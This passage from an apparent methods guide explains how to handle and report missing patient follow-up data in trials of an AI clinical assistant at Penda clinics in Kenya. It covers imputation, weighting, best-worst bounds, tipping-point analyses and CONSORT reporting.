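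The Penda figures illustrate the last step. If all 23,605 outcomes in the main period were known, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.26 percentage points, so W is 0.066. Imputing with treatment group as the only predictor would give a between-dataset variance, B, of about 0.105. With 60 datasets, the total variance is 0.173 and the standard error is 0.42 points, compared with 0.41 in the complete-case analysis. Imputation would gain nothing here because the imputed values add no information to the responders' data. Carpenter and Smuk prove this for any regression in which only the outcome is missing and no auxiliary variable is available. An analyst who filled in the values once and treated them as real would report a standard error of 0.26 and an interval that is much too narrow.

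The imputation model must also include every relationship examined in the main analysis. Carpenter and Smuk give an example from a British cohort born in 1958, in which the link between a mother's age and her child's lack of qualifications differed between families in social housing and others (p = 0.03). The p-value rose to 0.26 when a routine imputation left out this difference, and returned to 0.03 when they included it. The equivalent mistake in a trial of AI assistance is to leave treatment group out of the imputation model. At Penda, that would have shrunk the difference from 0.5 points to about 0.2.

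Readers can seldom check for such mistakes. *A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation* (Tan, Cro and colleagues, 2021) examined trials in *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 110 trials that imputed missing data under the missing-at-random assumption, five described the method completely, and more than half did not list the variables in the imputation model.

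### Weighting the responders instead

Inverse probability weighting leaves the missing outcomes blank and gives more weight to responders who were less likely to respond. The analyst models the probability that each patient responds, then gives each responder a weight of one divided by that probability. In the table above, a responder who returned to the clinic had a 20% chance of answering and gets a weight of 5. One who did not return gets 2.5. The weighted number of unwell patients is 60 × 5 + 188 × 2.5 = 770, the same as imputation gave.

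Imputation needs a good model of the outcome, and weighting needs a good model of who answers. *Doubly robust* methods use both models and give a consistent estimate if either is right, though they are harder to program.

Weighting works badly when some patients hardly ever respond. A responder from a group with a 2% response rate would count as 50 people, and one unusual answer could change the result. Carpenter and Smuk compare the results with and without the largest weights. In the 1958 cohort, dropping the 1% of records with weights above 3.06 made little difference.

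Agreement between weighted and unweighted results is weak evidence that missing data have not biased them. In a simulated example, *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* (2026) found nearly identical weighted and unweighted estimates, although responders and non-responders clearly differed. According to the article, such agreement does not formally support the missing-at-random assumption, because both analyses use only recorded characteristics.

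### How much return visits could correct

Penda's return-visit data are well suited to imputing missing outcomes because they cover almost everyone, and a patient who comes back unplanned is presumably more likely to be unwell. Return visits happen after the consultation, so the tool may influence them. Adjusting for them in the main analysis could therefore remove part of the tool's effect. Imputation avoids this because return visits go only into the model that predicts the missing outcomes. The analyst should fit that model separately in each group, in case clinicians with AI Consult more often tell patients to come back.

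The correction is complete only if return visits account for the whole link between illness and answering the telephone. In the invented trial described earlier, where the tool has no effect on illness but changes who answers the call, 40% of unwell patients and 3% of well patients return to the clinic.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share unwell | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
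| Responders only | 7.7% | 12.8% | 5.1 points |
| Imputed from return visits | 8.1% | 12.2% | 4.1 points |

Imputation removes only a fifth of the bias, because most unwell patients never return for follow-up and nothing in the records distinguishes them from patients who recovered.

An earlier measurement of the outcome usually works better. Carpenter and Smuk use an asthma trial in which only 37 of 90 patients on placebo and 71 of 90 on the lowest dose were still taking part after 12 weeks. Many had left after their breathing got worse, which the clinic had measured before they left. Among those who stayed, the drug increased the volume of air patients could breathe out in one second by 0.25 litres. Imputing the missing values using the earlier measurements raised the estimated benefit to 0.33 litres. A trial of AI assistance can collect similar measurements by calling patients more than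 once, as the 2026 Kenyan trial did on days 3 and 14. Among patients who can't be reached on day 14, the analysis can then distinguish those who were worse on day 3 from those who were already better.

### Keeping patients with their clinicians

Standard imputation programs treat patients as independent. Ma, Akhtar-Danesh and colleagues (2011) warned in *Imputation strategies for missing binary outcomes in cluster randomized trials* that this may make them unsuitable for cluster trials. If a clinician's patients with known outcomes do unusually badly, those with missing outcomes probably do too. A program that ignores the clinician fills in values that are too similar across clinicians, so the analysis underestimates how much clinicians differ and produces confidence intervals that are too narrow.

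Giving each clinician a separate fixed term in the imputation model causes the opposite problem. *Multiple imputation methods for bivariate outcomes in cluster randomised trials* (DiazOrdaz, Kenward and colleagues, 2016) compared the options in a simulation based on a trial of exercise in care homes. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, ignoring clusters produced confidence intervals that missed the true value too often, fixed terms produced intervals that were too wide, and multilevel imputation produced intervals that contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time. Multilevel imputation uses random effects for the clinicians, as the 2026 trial's main model did.

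This matters at Penda because the outcome is rare. Each clinician had about 85 responders in the main period, of whom three or four were not feeling better, and a few clinicians probably had none. For those clinicians, a model with fixed terms would estimate that all the missing patients were feeling better, while a multilevel model would estimate a somewhat below-average rate of not feeling better. Since Penda's clinicians work at more than one clinic, the model needs a term for the clinic too.

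If the analysis uses weighting to account for missing outcomes, the model that predicts who responds should include the clinic and the clinician, and the standard errors should be clustered by clinician.

### The best and worst cases

Standard imputation and weighting both assume that outcomes are missing at random. Best-worst and worst-best analyses do not rely on this assumption. Jakobsen and colleagues describe how the analyst assumes that everyone lost from one group did well and everyone lost from the other did badly, then reverses these assumptions. In the main period, about 7,623 patients with AI Consult and 6,886 without it did not respond.

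| Assumption about non-responders | With AI Consult | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those without AI Consult are unwell | 1.5% | 63.0% | −62 points |
| Only those with AI Consult are unwell | 63.0% | 1.7% | +61 points |
| All are unwell | 63.0% | 63.0% | About 0 |
| None is unwell | 1.5% | 1.7% | −0.2 points |

The data alone are therefore compatible with anything from a very large benefit to a very large harm. The range is 123 percentage points wide, which is the sum of the percentages with missing outcomes in the two groups (61.5% and 61.4%), so its width doesn't depend on what the responders reported.

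The third row resembles a convention in trials of treatments to stop smoking. In *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data*, Jackson, White and colleagues (2014) estimate from an informal review that about 80% of reports on such trials count everyone with a missing outcome as a smoker. At Penda, this rule would add thousands of assumed failures, which would obscure any difference between the groups. The rule also favours a group whose patients are easier to reach by telephone, because fewer of them are counted as failures.

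### The tipping point

A tipping-point analysis starts from the reported result and finds the smallest departure from its assumptions that would change the conclusion. Suppose non-responders without AI Consult fared like the responders in their group, so that 4.3% of the whole control group were unwell. The tool's advantage disappears if the AI group as a whole also reaches 4.3%. Responders make up 38.5% of that group, and r is the unknown rate among the rest:

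0.385 × 3.8% + 0.615 × r = 4.3%

This gives an r of 4.6%. The observed advantage disappears if 4.6% of the AI group's non-responders were unwell rather than 3.8%, a difference of about 60 people among 7,600.

The same calculation can be put in terms of why patients are missing. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2026) considers data in which only some of the missingness depends on the outcome, and describes how to calculate how much of it would have to do so to explain away a result. If some of the AI group's non-responders at Penda did not answer because they were unwell, and the rest were like responders, it would take fewer than one unwell patient per hundred non-responders to explain away the result.

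The difference in the Penda trial was not statistically significant. The tool would show a significant benefit if fewer than about 3.3% of the AI group's non-responders were unwell, and a significant harm if more than about 6.2% were. These thresholds still assume that the control group's non-responders were unwell at the same rate as its responders. They do not account for clustering, which would move them further apart.

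Investigators should also vary the assumption in both groups at once. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* (2026) describes plans to do this in the evoke and evoke+ trials with two-way tipping-point analyses. In these, analysts add penalties to the imputed values until the conclusion changes. The next table shows a similar analysis for Penda. It uses odds ratios that compare non-responders with responders in the same group, as Jackson and colleagues recommend. For example, if non-responders in the AI group have twice the odds of being unwell that responders have, 7.3% of the non-responders are unwell. Each entry is the difference between the groups in percentage points, and a minus sign favours AI Consult.

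| Non-responders' odds of being unwell | Half, without AI Consult | Equal, without | Double, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, with AI Consult | −0.4 | −1.6 | −4.1 |
| Equal, with AI Consult | +0.8 | −0.5 | −2.9 |
| Double, with AI Consult | +3.0 | +1.7 | −0.7 |

When non-responders differ from responders to the same degree in both groups, the difference between the groups stays small and favours the tool. In every other cell, that difference would be statistically significant if patients were independent, with some cells showing a benefit and others a harm.

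Jackson and colleagues found a much more stable result in a smoking trial in which 24% of 489 participants had no known outcome. The odds ratio for smoking was 0.72 under the missing-at-random assumption. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.79 when they doubled or halved the odds for the missing participants, and from 0.40 to 1.05 under extreme assumptions. Penda's result is less stable because more outcomes are missing and the observed difference is very small.

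### Choosing values a clinician would believe

Whether a doubling of the odds is plausible depends on why patients do not answer. Leurent, Crawford and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity analyses for trials with missing data*, point out that people who fail to stop smoking or lose weight may be reluctant to admit it, so the missing outcomes in those trials are probably worse than the observed ones. The direction is less obvious in a primary care clinic, where patients may not pick up because they are in hospital or because they have recovered and gone back to work. Either reason could be more common in one group than in the other.

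The best values come from tracing a random sample of non-responders. Jackson and colleagues cite a hospital trial in which investigators telephoned participants who had missed their appointments and found that all of them had gone back to smoking.

The 2026 Kenyan trial could supply rougher values for Penda, because its patients who missed the first call but answered a later one resemble the people Penda never reached in 2025. Comparing these late responders' outcomes with those of patients who answered the first call, within each group, would show whether an odds ratio of 1.2 or 3 is more realistic. The match is imperfect because everyone in the trial had agreed to take the calls.

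Investigators can also ask clinicians for their best guesses about the missing outcomes and how sure they are. Carpenter and Smuk describe a trial of treatments for ruptured aneurysms in which the investigators did this, and report that a critic doubted the experts had understood the questions. A question such as "of 100 patients who don't answer, how many are still ill?" is easier to answer sensibly than one about log odds. Wherever the range comes from, investigators should fix it before they see the result, because afterwards they will be tempted to choose one that stops just short of the tipping point.

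### Building the departure into the imputation

Multiple imputation can incorporate the plausible values the investigators have chosen. In *delta-based* imputation, the analyst imputes as usual, then shifts the predicted log odds for patients with missing outcomes by an amount called delta and draws their outcomes again. A delta of 0.69 doubles the odds. Each group can have its own delta, and the analyst repeats the procedure across the range of plausible values. Unlike the simple arithmetic above, this method accounts for the return visits, the clinicians and the uncertainty from imputation.

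*Reference-based* imputation fills in missing values using another group in the trial. For example, the analyst may assume that patients lost from the treatment group fared like those in the control group. In the asthma trial, the drug's estimated benefit was 0.28 litres under the missing-at-random assumption in Carpenter and Smuk's main model. The estimate fell to 0.23 litres when they assumed that patients who left the drug group continued as if on placebo. It fell to 0.13 litres, and was no longer significant, when they instead assumed that patients who left the placebo group had started taking the drug.

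Assuming that the AI group's non-responders fared like the control group reduces the difference in the Penda data from 0.5 points to 0.2. This assumption is cautious when claiming a benefit, but it is wrong for a trial meant to detect harm because it shrinks a harmful effect just as much. A safety analysis should use deltas that worsen the assumed outcomes of the AI group's missing patients.

Few trials use either method. Tan and colleagues found that 16 of the 1,267 trials published in the two journals from 2014 to 2019 did. Nine of the 16 used a delta, and only two of those gave any justification for its size. Fourteen trials used such imputation to check their main result, of which 12 got a similar answer and two got a contradictory one. This is somewhat reassuring, but investigators can always get a similar answer by choosing a small enough delta.

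### When 1% missing is a lot

Agweyu and colleagues analysed only complete cases in the 2026 trial, citing the low proportion of missing data. Jakobsen and colleagues accept this as a rule of thumb when less than about 5% is missing, but only if it is also implausible that one group specifically lost, say, its sickest patients. The trial lost 61 patients with AI Consult and 29 without it, so the second condition may not hold, and Jakobsen and colleagues then suggest calculating best-case and worst-case results.

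| Outcome in the 2026 trial | Events recorded, with / without AI | Best case for AI | Worst case for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 / 94 | 2.1% against 2.6% | 3.4% against 2.0% |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 / 17 | 0.3% against 1.0% | 1.6% against 0.4% |

For hospitalisation or death, the possible effect ranges from a 70% reduction in risk to more than four times the risk. In the AI group, the trial lost more than four patients to follow-up for every serious event it recorded. Comparing the number of missing patients with the number of events is therefore more informative than comparing it with the number enrolled.

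The tipping points are more encouraging. The AI group would have the higher rate if four of its 61 lost patients had serious events and none of the control group's 29 did. That is a risk of about 7% among the AI group's lost patients, more than 20 times the risk among the patients the trial followed. For the harm to be statistically significant, around 18 of the 61, or nearly 30%, would need to have had events. If the lost patients in both groups had ten times the usual risk, about two events would be missing from the AI group and one from the control group, and the comparison would hardly change. A few missing events could therefore reverse the direction of the result, but missing follow-up is unlikely to hide a large harm in this trial. Chance is the bigger source of uncertainty because the trial recorded only 31 events.

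### Are the extreme bounds too pessimistic to use?

Carpenter and Smuk object that when a lot of data is missing, implausible assumptions can often overturn a conclusion, so showing that they do has little practical value. The worst case in the Penda bounds, for example, assumes that all of 7,623 patients stayed unwell and all of 6,886 others recovered, even though both groups were seen in the same clinics.

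Penda's records make that scenario hard to believe. If 40% of unwell patients and 3% of well ones come back, as in the invented trial, then in the worst case about 26% of the AI group and under 4% of the control group would have come back. The actual figures were 6.0% and 6.2%. If we also assume that the tool doesn't change who comes back, these figures imply a true difference of between about 2 points in the tool's favour and 1 point against it. Penda could replace the invented 40% and 3% with estimates from its responders, but these would be reliable only if non-responders come back for the same reasons.

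The bounds are still worth calculating because they need no assumptions about the missing data, and a result that holds across the bounds needs no further defence against concerns about missingness. Carpenter and Smuk describe a study of sudden infant death in which about 60% of the data on parents' alcohol and drug use were missing. For alcohol, they made the worst-case assumption that, among mothers with missing data, all those whose babies had died had been drinking and none of the others had. The link between bed-sharing and sudden infant death remained statistically significant up to about 8 weeks of age, compared with 14 weeks under the usual assumption.

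The worst case should be taken more seriously for deaths and hospital admissions than for patients' reports of how they feel, because those events can keep a patient from answering. A trial report can give the bounds in one sentence and use the remaining space for the tipping point and evidence about how likely it is.

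## Deciding when a result is exploratory, and reporting it as such

An exploratory result suggests a hypothesis but does not test it. Investigators should set the rule for calling a result exploratory before they see the data, because afterwards they can easily apply the label only to unwelcome results. For the patient reports in the 2025 Penda study, Korom and colleagues followed a procedure from Jakobsen and colleagues' published guide.

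### The procedure, step by step

Jakobsen and colleagues want the analyst to answer these questions before imputing anything:

1. **Is less than about 5% missing?** If so, and if neither group is likely to have lost its sickest or healthiest patients in particular, the analyst can use the complete cases.
2. **Are only outcomes missing, with no auxiliary variables to predict them?** Imputation then adds no information, and the analyst can again use the complete cases.
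3. **Are the data almost certainly missing completely at random?** The complete cases then give an unbiased answer with less precision.
4. **Is a very large share missing, for example more than 40% on an important variable?** The analyst should then consider reporting only the complete cases and discussing their limits, and the results can only generate hypotheses. Data missing completely at random are a rare exception.
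5. **Is it implausible even that the data are missing at random?** No statistical method can then be trusted to remove the bias, and the conclusion should reflect the whole range between the best and worst cases.

If none of this applies, the analyst can impute the missing outcomes, and should report the complete-case result alongside.

A "yes" at the second step determines which method to use but not how far to believe the result, so a trial with 60% of its outcomes missing still has to go through the fourth and fifth steps.

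The fourth step partly addresses a worry of Jakobsen and colleagues that imputing a large share of the data may suggest that the results are confirmatory. If Korom and colleagues had imputed the missing patient reports, their table could have shown 23,605 visits in the main study period, including about 14,500 whose outcomes came from a model. The study would have looked large and complete to a reader skimming the table.

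Imputation done properly doesn't make the evidence look more precise, because the pooled confidence interval stays about as wide as before. The complete-case table can mislead too, because about 9,100 answers can seem like enough to a reader who doesn't know how many are missing. Either method is acceptable if the report gives the number of known outcomes next to the result.

### How the 2025 Penda study applied it

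Penda's follow-up calls fail the first step, because 61% of the answers are missing. The second step doesn't apply, because return visits and other records help predict the missing answers. The third doesn't apply either, because people who answer a clinic's call can't be expected to be a random sample of its patients. The fourth step does apply, and in line with it, Korom and colleagues reported a complete-case analysis and described it as exploratory. They added that the study was too small to detect a difference of the size they observed.

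The study's main outcome was missing for an even larger share of visits, about 86%, because physicians rated only 5,666 of them. But the investigators chose those visits at random, so this is the rare exception in the fourth step. The label "exploratory" therefore applies to a particular outcome and does not have to cover the whole study.

Other history-taking scores are missing because the chief complaint field was blank in the records after 9 April. Korom and colleagues therefore left out the history scores for the last nine days of the study. The gap affected both groups and was unrelated to how well clinicians took a history. But it removed the days when clinicians had the most practice with the tool, so the result describes a slightly earlier stage of the rollout.

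Unplanned return visits also need to be considered separately, because they come from clinic records. They are in the same table as the outcomes patients reported by phone, so a reader who discounts the whole table because of the missing calls would ignore the patient outcome with the most complete data.

### Where the 40% figure comes from

Jakobsen and colleagues cite one paper for the 40% figure, *Developing a prognostic model in the presence of missing data* (Clark and Altman, 2003). It is about predicting survival in women with ovarian cancer, not about a trial. Of the 1,189 women studied, 842 had died. Many records lacked one or more of the predictors, and a complete-case analysis would have kept only 518 women. Clark and Altman instead imputed the missing predictors, with three real values for every imputed one, and obtained a model that predicted survival better.

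The abstract recommends imputation when the reason for the missing values is known, particularly if the available data can explain it, and sets no upper limit on missing data. Since 56% of the women had incomplete data, this is close to the opposite of the advice Jakobsen and colleagues cite the paper for.

An earlier analysis of the same women makes the citation look even weaker. Clark, Stewart and colleagues (2001), in *A prognostic model for ovarian cancer*, had follow-up information on all 1,189 women, having checked whether those lost to follow-up were still alive. All the missing values were in the predictors. One predictor, a score for how active the patient was, was missing for 511 women (43%). Clark and colleagues imputed it and kept it in their final model, although the proportion missing was above the later 40% limit. *Survival Analysis Part IV*, a tutorial that draws on the same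 data, likewise recommends looking into methods that accommodate missing values unless only a few are missing.

Penda has the reverse problem because it has each patient's age, clinic and diagnosis but lacks the outcome. An analyst missing a predictor can still learn from whether the patient survived, but if a patient never answers the call, the only evidence about recovery is whatever the records suggest.

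The 40% figure is therefore best read as the judgement of Jakobsen and colleagues, who based their guide on discussions among themselves and a reading of the literature. It may still be sensible, but an investigator who cites it should not present it as an empirical finding, and a trial missing 39% of its outcomes is in no better position than one missing 41%.

### Imputation with 90% of the outcomes missing

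Madley-Dowd, Hughes and colleagues (2019) challenge the rule most directly in *The proportion of missing data should not be used to guide decisions*. They simulated studies of 1,000 people with an outcome, an exposure and eleven auxiliary variables. They then deleted between 1% and 90% of the outcomes and tried to recover the known effect of the exposure, repeating each scenario 1,000 times.

In one set of simulations, the chance that an outcome was missing depended on the exposure and on one of the auxiliary variables. The table shows the share of complete-case bias that imputation removed with and without that variable in the imputation model.

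| Outcomes missing | Variable left out | Variable included |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 98% |
| 40% | None | 98% |
| 60% | None | Nearly all |
| 90% | 1% | Nearly all |

The remaining bias depended on whether the model included the cause of the missingness. The share missing made almost no difference. The models in the middle column included another auxiliary variable, but it was unrelated to who went missing, so it did not reduce the bias.

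Madley-Dowd and colleagues also show that the percentage of data missing is a poor guide to precision. They prefer the *fraction of missing information*, which is roughly the share of an estimate's variance that comes from not knowing the missing values. The standard error was 0.032 with 40% of outcomes missing and weak auxiliary variables, but 0.030 with 80% missing and very good auxiliary variables.

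At Penda, imputing from treatment group alone gives a fraction of missing information of about 61%, the same as the share of outcomes missing. Adding return visits to the imputation model would lower it only to about 56%, if they predicted illness as well as they did in the earlier invented trial. Even a low fraction would not indicate whether the result is biased, because the calculation assumes the imputation model is correct.

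Madley-Dowd and colleagues then used real data from a British cohort to test whether children of mothers who smoked in pregnancy had lower IQ scores at 15. The scores were missing for 62% of 11,911 children, about the same share as at Penda. Imputation models with more of the useful variables gave a stronger association and led to a different conclusion from the complete-case analysis. The best predictor was the child's IQ at age 8. Penda has little comparable data. Its staff called some of the sicker patients after one day to ask whether they had got worse, but only about 500 answered.

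### Can a trial rely on that result?

The simulations worked because Madley-Dowd and colleagues had deleted the outcomes themselves and so knew the rule for which were missing. In a real trial, investigators can list plausible reasons for a missed call and include the corresponding variables, but they can't check whether the list is complete. If patients fail to answer because they are in hospital, and nothing in the clinic's records reflects this, the trial is in the middle column of the table, and imputation won't reduce the bias.

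Madley-Dowd and colleagues acknowledge that researchers seldom know for certain which variables are related to missingness. When there are few complete cases, they recommend trying several imputation models and departures from the missing-at-random assumption. Their main simulations also used a continuous outcome. Penda's outcome is a yes-or-no event with fewer than 200 cases among the responders in each group, which gives an analyst much less information for building a model.

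A complete-case analysis also rests on assumptions that researchers can't verify from the trial data. If they refuse to impute because they can't prove that outcomes are missing at random, and instead drop the patients without outcomes, they replace one untested assumption with another that is often harder to believe.

A large share of missing data is no reason to avoid imputation, as Madley-Dowd and colleagues argue. But Jakobsen and colleagues are right that a result with that much missing data can't confirm anything without good evidence about why the data are missing. When that evidence is lacking, an investigator can still impute as a sensitivity analysis and call the result exploratory.

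### Why no single percentage works

A short calculation shows how the share missing affects a result. For each group, take the gap between non-responders and responders in the percentage who are unwell. If both groups lost the same share of patients, then

true difference = difference among responders + share missing × (gap in the AI group − gap in the control group)

Suppose responders show a benefit of 0.5 percentage points, as at Penda. The benefit disappears if the two gaps differ by 0.5 divided by the share missing:

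| Share missing in each group | Difference between the gaps that cancels a 0.5-point benefit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50 points |
| 5% | 10 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 40% | 1.3 points |
| 61% | 0.8 points |

Results become steadily more fragile as more data go missing, with no sudden change at 40%. The size of the effect matters just as much. With 40% missing, a 10-point benefit would be cancelled only if the gap in outcomes between patients with and without follow-up data differed by 25 points between the trial groups, which is hard to imagine in a primary care clinic. A 0.5-point benefit with only 5% missing could vanish if illness kept more patients from answering in one group than in the other.

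Investigators can specify in the protocol how much non-responders in each group could plausibly differ from responders, and call the result exploratory if any value in that range would change the conclusion. The percentage of missing responses is still useful as a warning during the trial, because it is available long before anyone can calculate a tipping point.

### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

Recent guidance has moved away from fixed limits on missing data. Schaefer, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Values in Empirical Research*, conclude that there is no clear rule for how much missing data is acceptable when imputing. They consider the reason data are missing more important than the amount, and recommend sensitivity analyses wherever the assumption that data are missing at random is in doubt. They warn that if this assumption is wrong, imputation can be at least as biased as a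 complete-case analysis.

*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for trial protocols, states that methods for handling missing data, including complete-case analysis, typically rely on unverifiable assumptions. It therefore emphasises preventing missing data.

Protocols have been slower to change. The analysis plan for the trial *Resuscitation in paediatric septic shock using vitamin C and hydrocortisone (RESPOND)* provides for imputation as a sensitivity analysis if more than 10% of primary outcomes are missing. *The Effect of the DemensiaKITA Mobile Health App Intervention*, a protocol for a non-randomised study of dementia caregivers in Malaysia, sets the threshold at 20%. In the trial described in *Non-inferiority Assessment of Maternal Adherence to Supplements*, which involves pregnant women in Nepal, the investigators will analyse complete cases if less than 10% of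 the data are missing. Above that, they will consider imputation if the data are missing at random, which they intend to determine from the distribution of baseline variables. That check can't show whether missingness also depends on the missing outcomes.

These limits determine when to impute, but not how strongly to word the conclusion, and many trial reports give readers little help in judging that. *How is missing data handled in cluster randomized controlled trials*, a review of British trials published from 1997 to 2024, lists several that imputed data without stating any assumption about why the data were missing.

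### Missing, unplanned or too small

Missing data, an unplanned analysis and too few patients are all reasons to doubt that a result confirms anything, and each problem needs a different remedy.

| Problem | What can go wrong | Remedy | Example from Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many outcomes missing | Bias of unknown size and direction | Better follow-up, or tracing a random sample of non-responders | Recovery at the 8-day call, 2025 |
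| Analysis chosen after seeing the data | A chance pattern looks like a finding | A planned test on new data | Care sought outside Penda after inappropriate medicines, 2025 |
| Too few patients or events | The interval includes both benefit and harm | A larger trial, or pooling with other trials | Treatment failure, 2026 |

An underpowered result is, strictly speaking, inconclusive rather than exploratory. Investigators who planned a test and followed nearly everyone have tested their hypothesis, even if the trial was too small to settle it. The risk of a false positive is still 5%, but a significant result from such a trial tends to exaggerate the effect. If AI Consult truly lowered the share of patients not feeling better by 0.5 percentage points, the 2025 study had only about a 23% chance of detecting it, even with no bias from missing calls. The observed benefit would have had to be at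 least 0.8 points to reach significance, 60% more than the true benefit.

Many results have more than one of these problems. The 2026 trial's comparison of hospitalisations and deaths was both unplanned and far too small. The 2025 follow-up calls were too few and mostly unanswered. Detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.8% with 80% power would take about 49,000 answered calls, or 127,000 visits at Penda's response rate, even ignoring clustering. A study that large would produce a narrow interval but leave the same unknown bias from unanswered calls, and readers would be more inclined to believe the result.

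An analysis planned in advance can still be exploratory. The RESPOND plan lists three extra comparisons between its treatments and labels them exploratory. If the steering committee or a journal's reviewers request more analyses later, the investigators will list those as exploratory too and declare them post hoc. Readers can then see which comparisons the investigators planned before they saw the data.

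### What the label commits investigators to

An investigator who calls a result exploratory cannot use it to claim that a tool is beneficial or safe. Safety claims easily get into abstracts, as the 2026 trial's statement that the assistance "was safe" shows. An exploratory result also cannot show that the tool makes no difference. Because the 2025 study's result is labelled exploratory, no one should use 3.8% against 4.3% as evidence for AI Consult, or the lack of a significant difference as evidence against it.

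Korom and colleagues write that the share of patients still unwell "fell slightly" from 4.3% to 3.8%. These percentages come from two groups of different patients, and "fell" suggests that the tool caused a change. It would be more accurate to write that the share was lower among responders in the AI group.

Trial reports should put confidence intervals before p-values. The study gives a p-value for the difference between the groups but no interval, which would at least have shown that the data are compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or a small harm. Intervals and p-values both account only for chance, so a report also needs a sensitivity analysis alongside them to show how the missing answers could change the result.

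Readers also need to know why outcomes are missing in each group. The main text of the 2025 study gives the response rate by group but not why calls failed. The response rate would be the same whether three thousand patients had wrong numbers listed or were too ill to talk. The checklist in *12.2 Reporting*, from Stef van Buuren's textbook on imputation, starts with the number of missing values and the reasons for them. If people drop out at different times, it recommends a separate count for each occasion.

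The same caution has to appear in the abstract and the press release, because many readers see nothing else. The abstract of the 2025 study leaves out the patients' reports. It gives the reductions in clinical errors and adds that all clinicians surveyed in the AI group thought the tool had improved their care. Only 36 of the group's 57 clinicians (63%) answered the survey, and those who disliked the tool may well have been less inclined to respond. The main text includes a warning to interpret the survey with caution because of the missing responses, but the abstract doesn't mention them.

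One sentence would have been enough to cover what patients reported: "Fewer than four in ten patients answered a follow-up call, so we cannot say whether they recovered better." The same wording would work just as well in a press release.

### What reporting guidelines require

CONSORT is the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which has 30 items, including new ones on handling missing data and assessing harms. Korom and colleagues followed SQUIRE 2.0, a guideline for quality improvement studies, so they did not have to meet these items. The table applies them to the study anyway because its readers have the same questions as readers of a trial.

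| CONSORT 2025 item | What to report | In the 2025 Penda study |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Whether the trial tests superiority or non-inferiority, or is exploratory | Exploratory for the patients' reports |
| 10, 21d and 28 | Which outcomes and analyses were unplanned, and why investigators added them | The comparison of outside care after inappropriate medicines |
| 15 | How investigators defined harms, and whether they looked for them systematically | Staff reports, which are not systematic |
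| 21b and 21c | Who is in each analysis, and how investigators handled missing data | Responders only |
| 22b | Losses and exclusions in each group, with reasons | Response by group, plus the reasons why calls failed |
| 26 | Patients analysed, patients with data, and both absolute and relative effects | Counts for the main study period, and the difference with its interval |
| 27 | All harms in each group | Seven safety reports with AI Consult and five without |
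| 30 | Possible bias, imprecision and limits on generalising | The 61% of missing answers |

Item 26 would do most to prevent misunderstanding, because it puts the number of patients with a known outcome next to each result. A reader then doesn't have to look for the response rate in another table. In the 2025 study, the table of patient outcomes gives percentages without the number of patients they are based on.

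Hopewell and colleagues also warn against abstracts that distort the results (spin) or report only the significant ones. By that standard, an abstract that reports clinicians' errors should also report what happened to patients.

Under the CONSORT-AI extension, published in 2020, investigators should report the version of the AI system, how people used its output in their decisions, and how they identified and analysed its errors. If they did no such error analysis, they should justify leaving it out. The version needs particular care in the 2025 study because Penda changed the tool's instructions and alert thresholds during the first month. Results for the main study period therefore reflect a more stable tool than results for the whole study.

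The CONSORT extension on harms focuses on how investigators looked for harm and on absolute figures for each group. Hopewell and colleagues added parts of it to the main checklist. In absolute terms, Penda had 3.4 safety reports per 10,000 visits with AI Consult and 2.6 without it. A note should explain that staff filed these reports voluntarily, so the figures can't be read as rates of harm.

Following a reporting checklist doesn't strengthen the evidence. Hopewell and colleagues stress that CONSORT is not a tool for assessing quality. A report can meet all 30 items even if the trial is missing most of its outcome data, although readers will at least know that the data are missing.

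### A model paragraph for the 2025 data

The paragraph below reports the patients' answers in the way described above:

> **Patients' reports of recovery (exploratory).** Penda's call centre phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the main study period, patients answered after about 4,765 of 12,388 visits with AI Consult (38.5%) and 4,331 of 11,217 without it (38.6%). Among patients who answered, 3.8% with AI Consult and 4.3% without it were not feeling better, a difference of −0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.3 to 0.3). This interval allows for chance but not for missing answers. If non-responders in each group had between half and twice the responders' odds of not feeling better, the difference could range from 4.1 points in favour of AI Consult to 3.0 points against it. Clinic records, which do not depend on the calls, show an unplanned return after 6.0% of visits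 with AI Consult and 6.2% without it (difference −0.2 points, −0.8 to 0.4). Callers did not ask every patient about hospital admission or death. These data do not show whether AI Consult helped patients recover, made no difference or harmed them.

The answer counts are estimates based on the overall response rates. Penda could replace them with exact counts, widen the intervals to allow for clustering by clinician, and add the reasons for unanswered calls in each group.

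The patients' reports were good enough to justify spending money on better follow-up. Planners of a larger trial could also realistically start by assuming that about 4% of responders will not feel better after eight days and that the call centre will reach fewer than four in ten patients. The reports gave Penda no reason to switch the tool off immediately, but callers didn't ask about admissions, so they would have missed many of the events that might have justified doing so.

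The results would not justify telling patients or a health ministry that AI Consult is safe, or that people recover faster when their clinician has it. They also would not justify withdrawing the tool as useless, cutting senior supervision on the grounds that the software catches mistakes, or calculating a cost per patient cured. Penda could reasonably keep the tool because physicians found fewer errors in the notes of clinicians who had it. The error ratings would be the only evidence for that decision, which would also assume that fewer errors in the notes eventually mean fewer sick patients.
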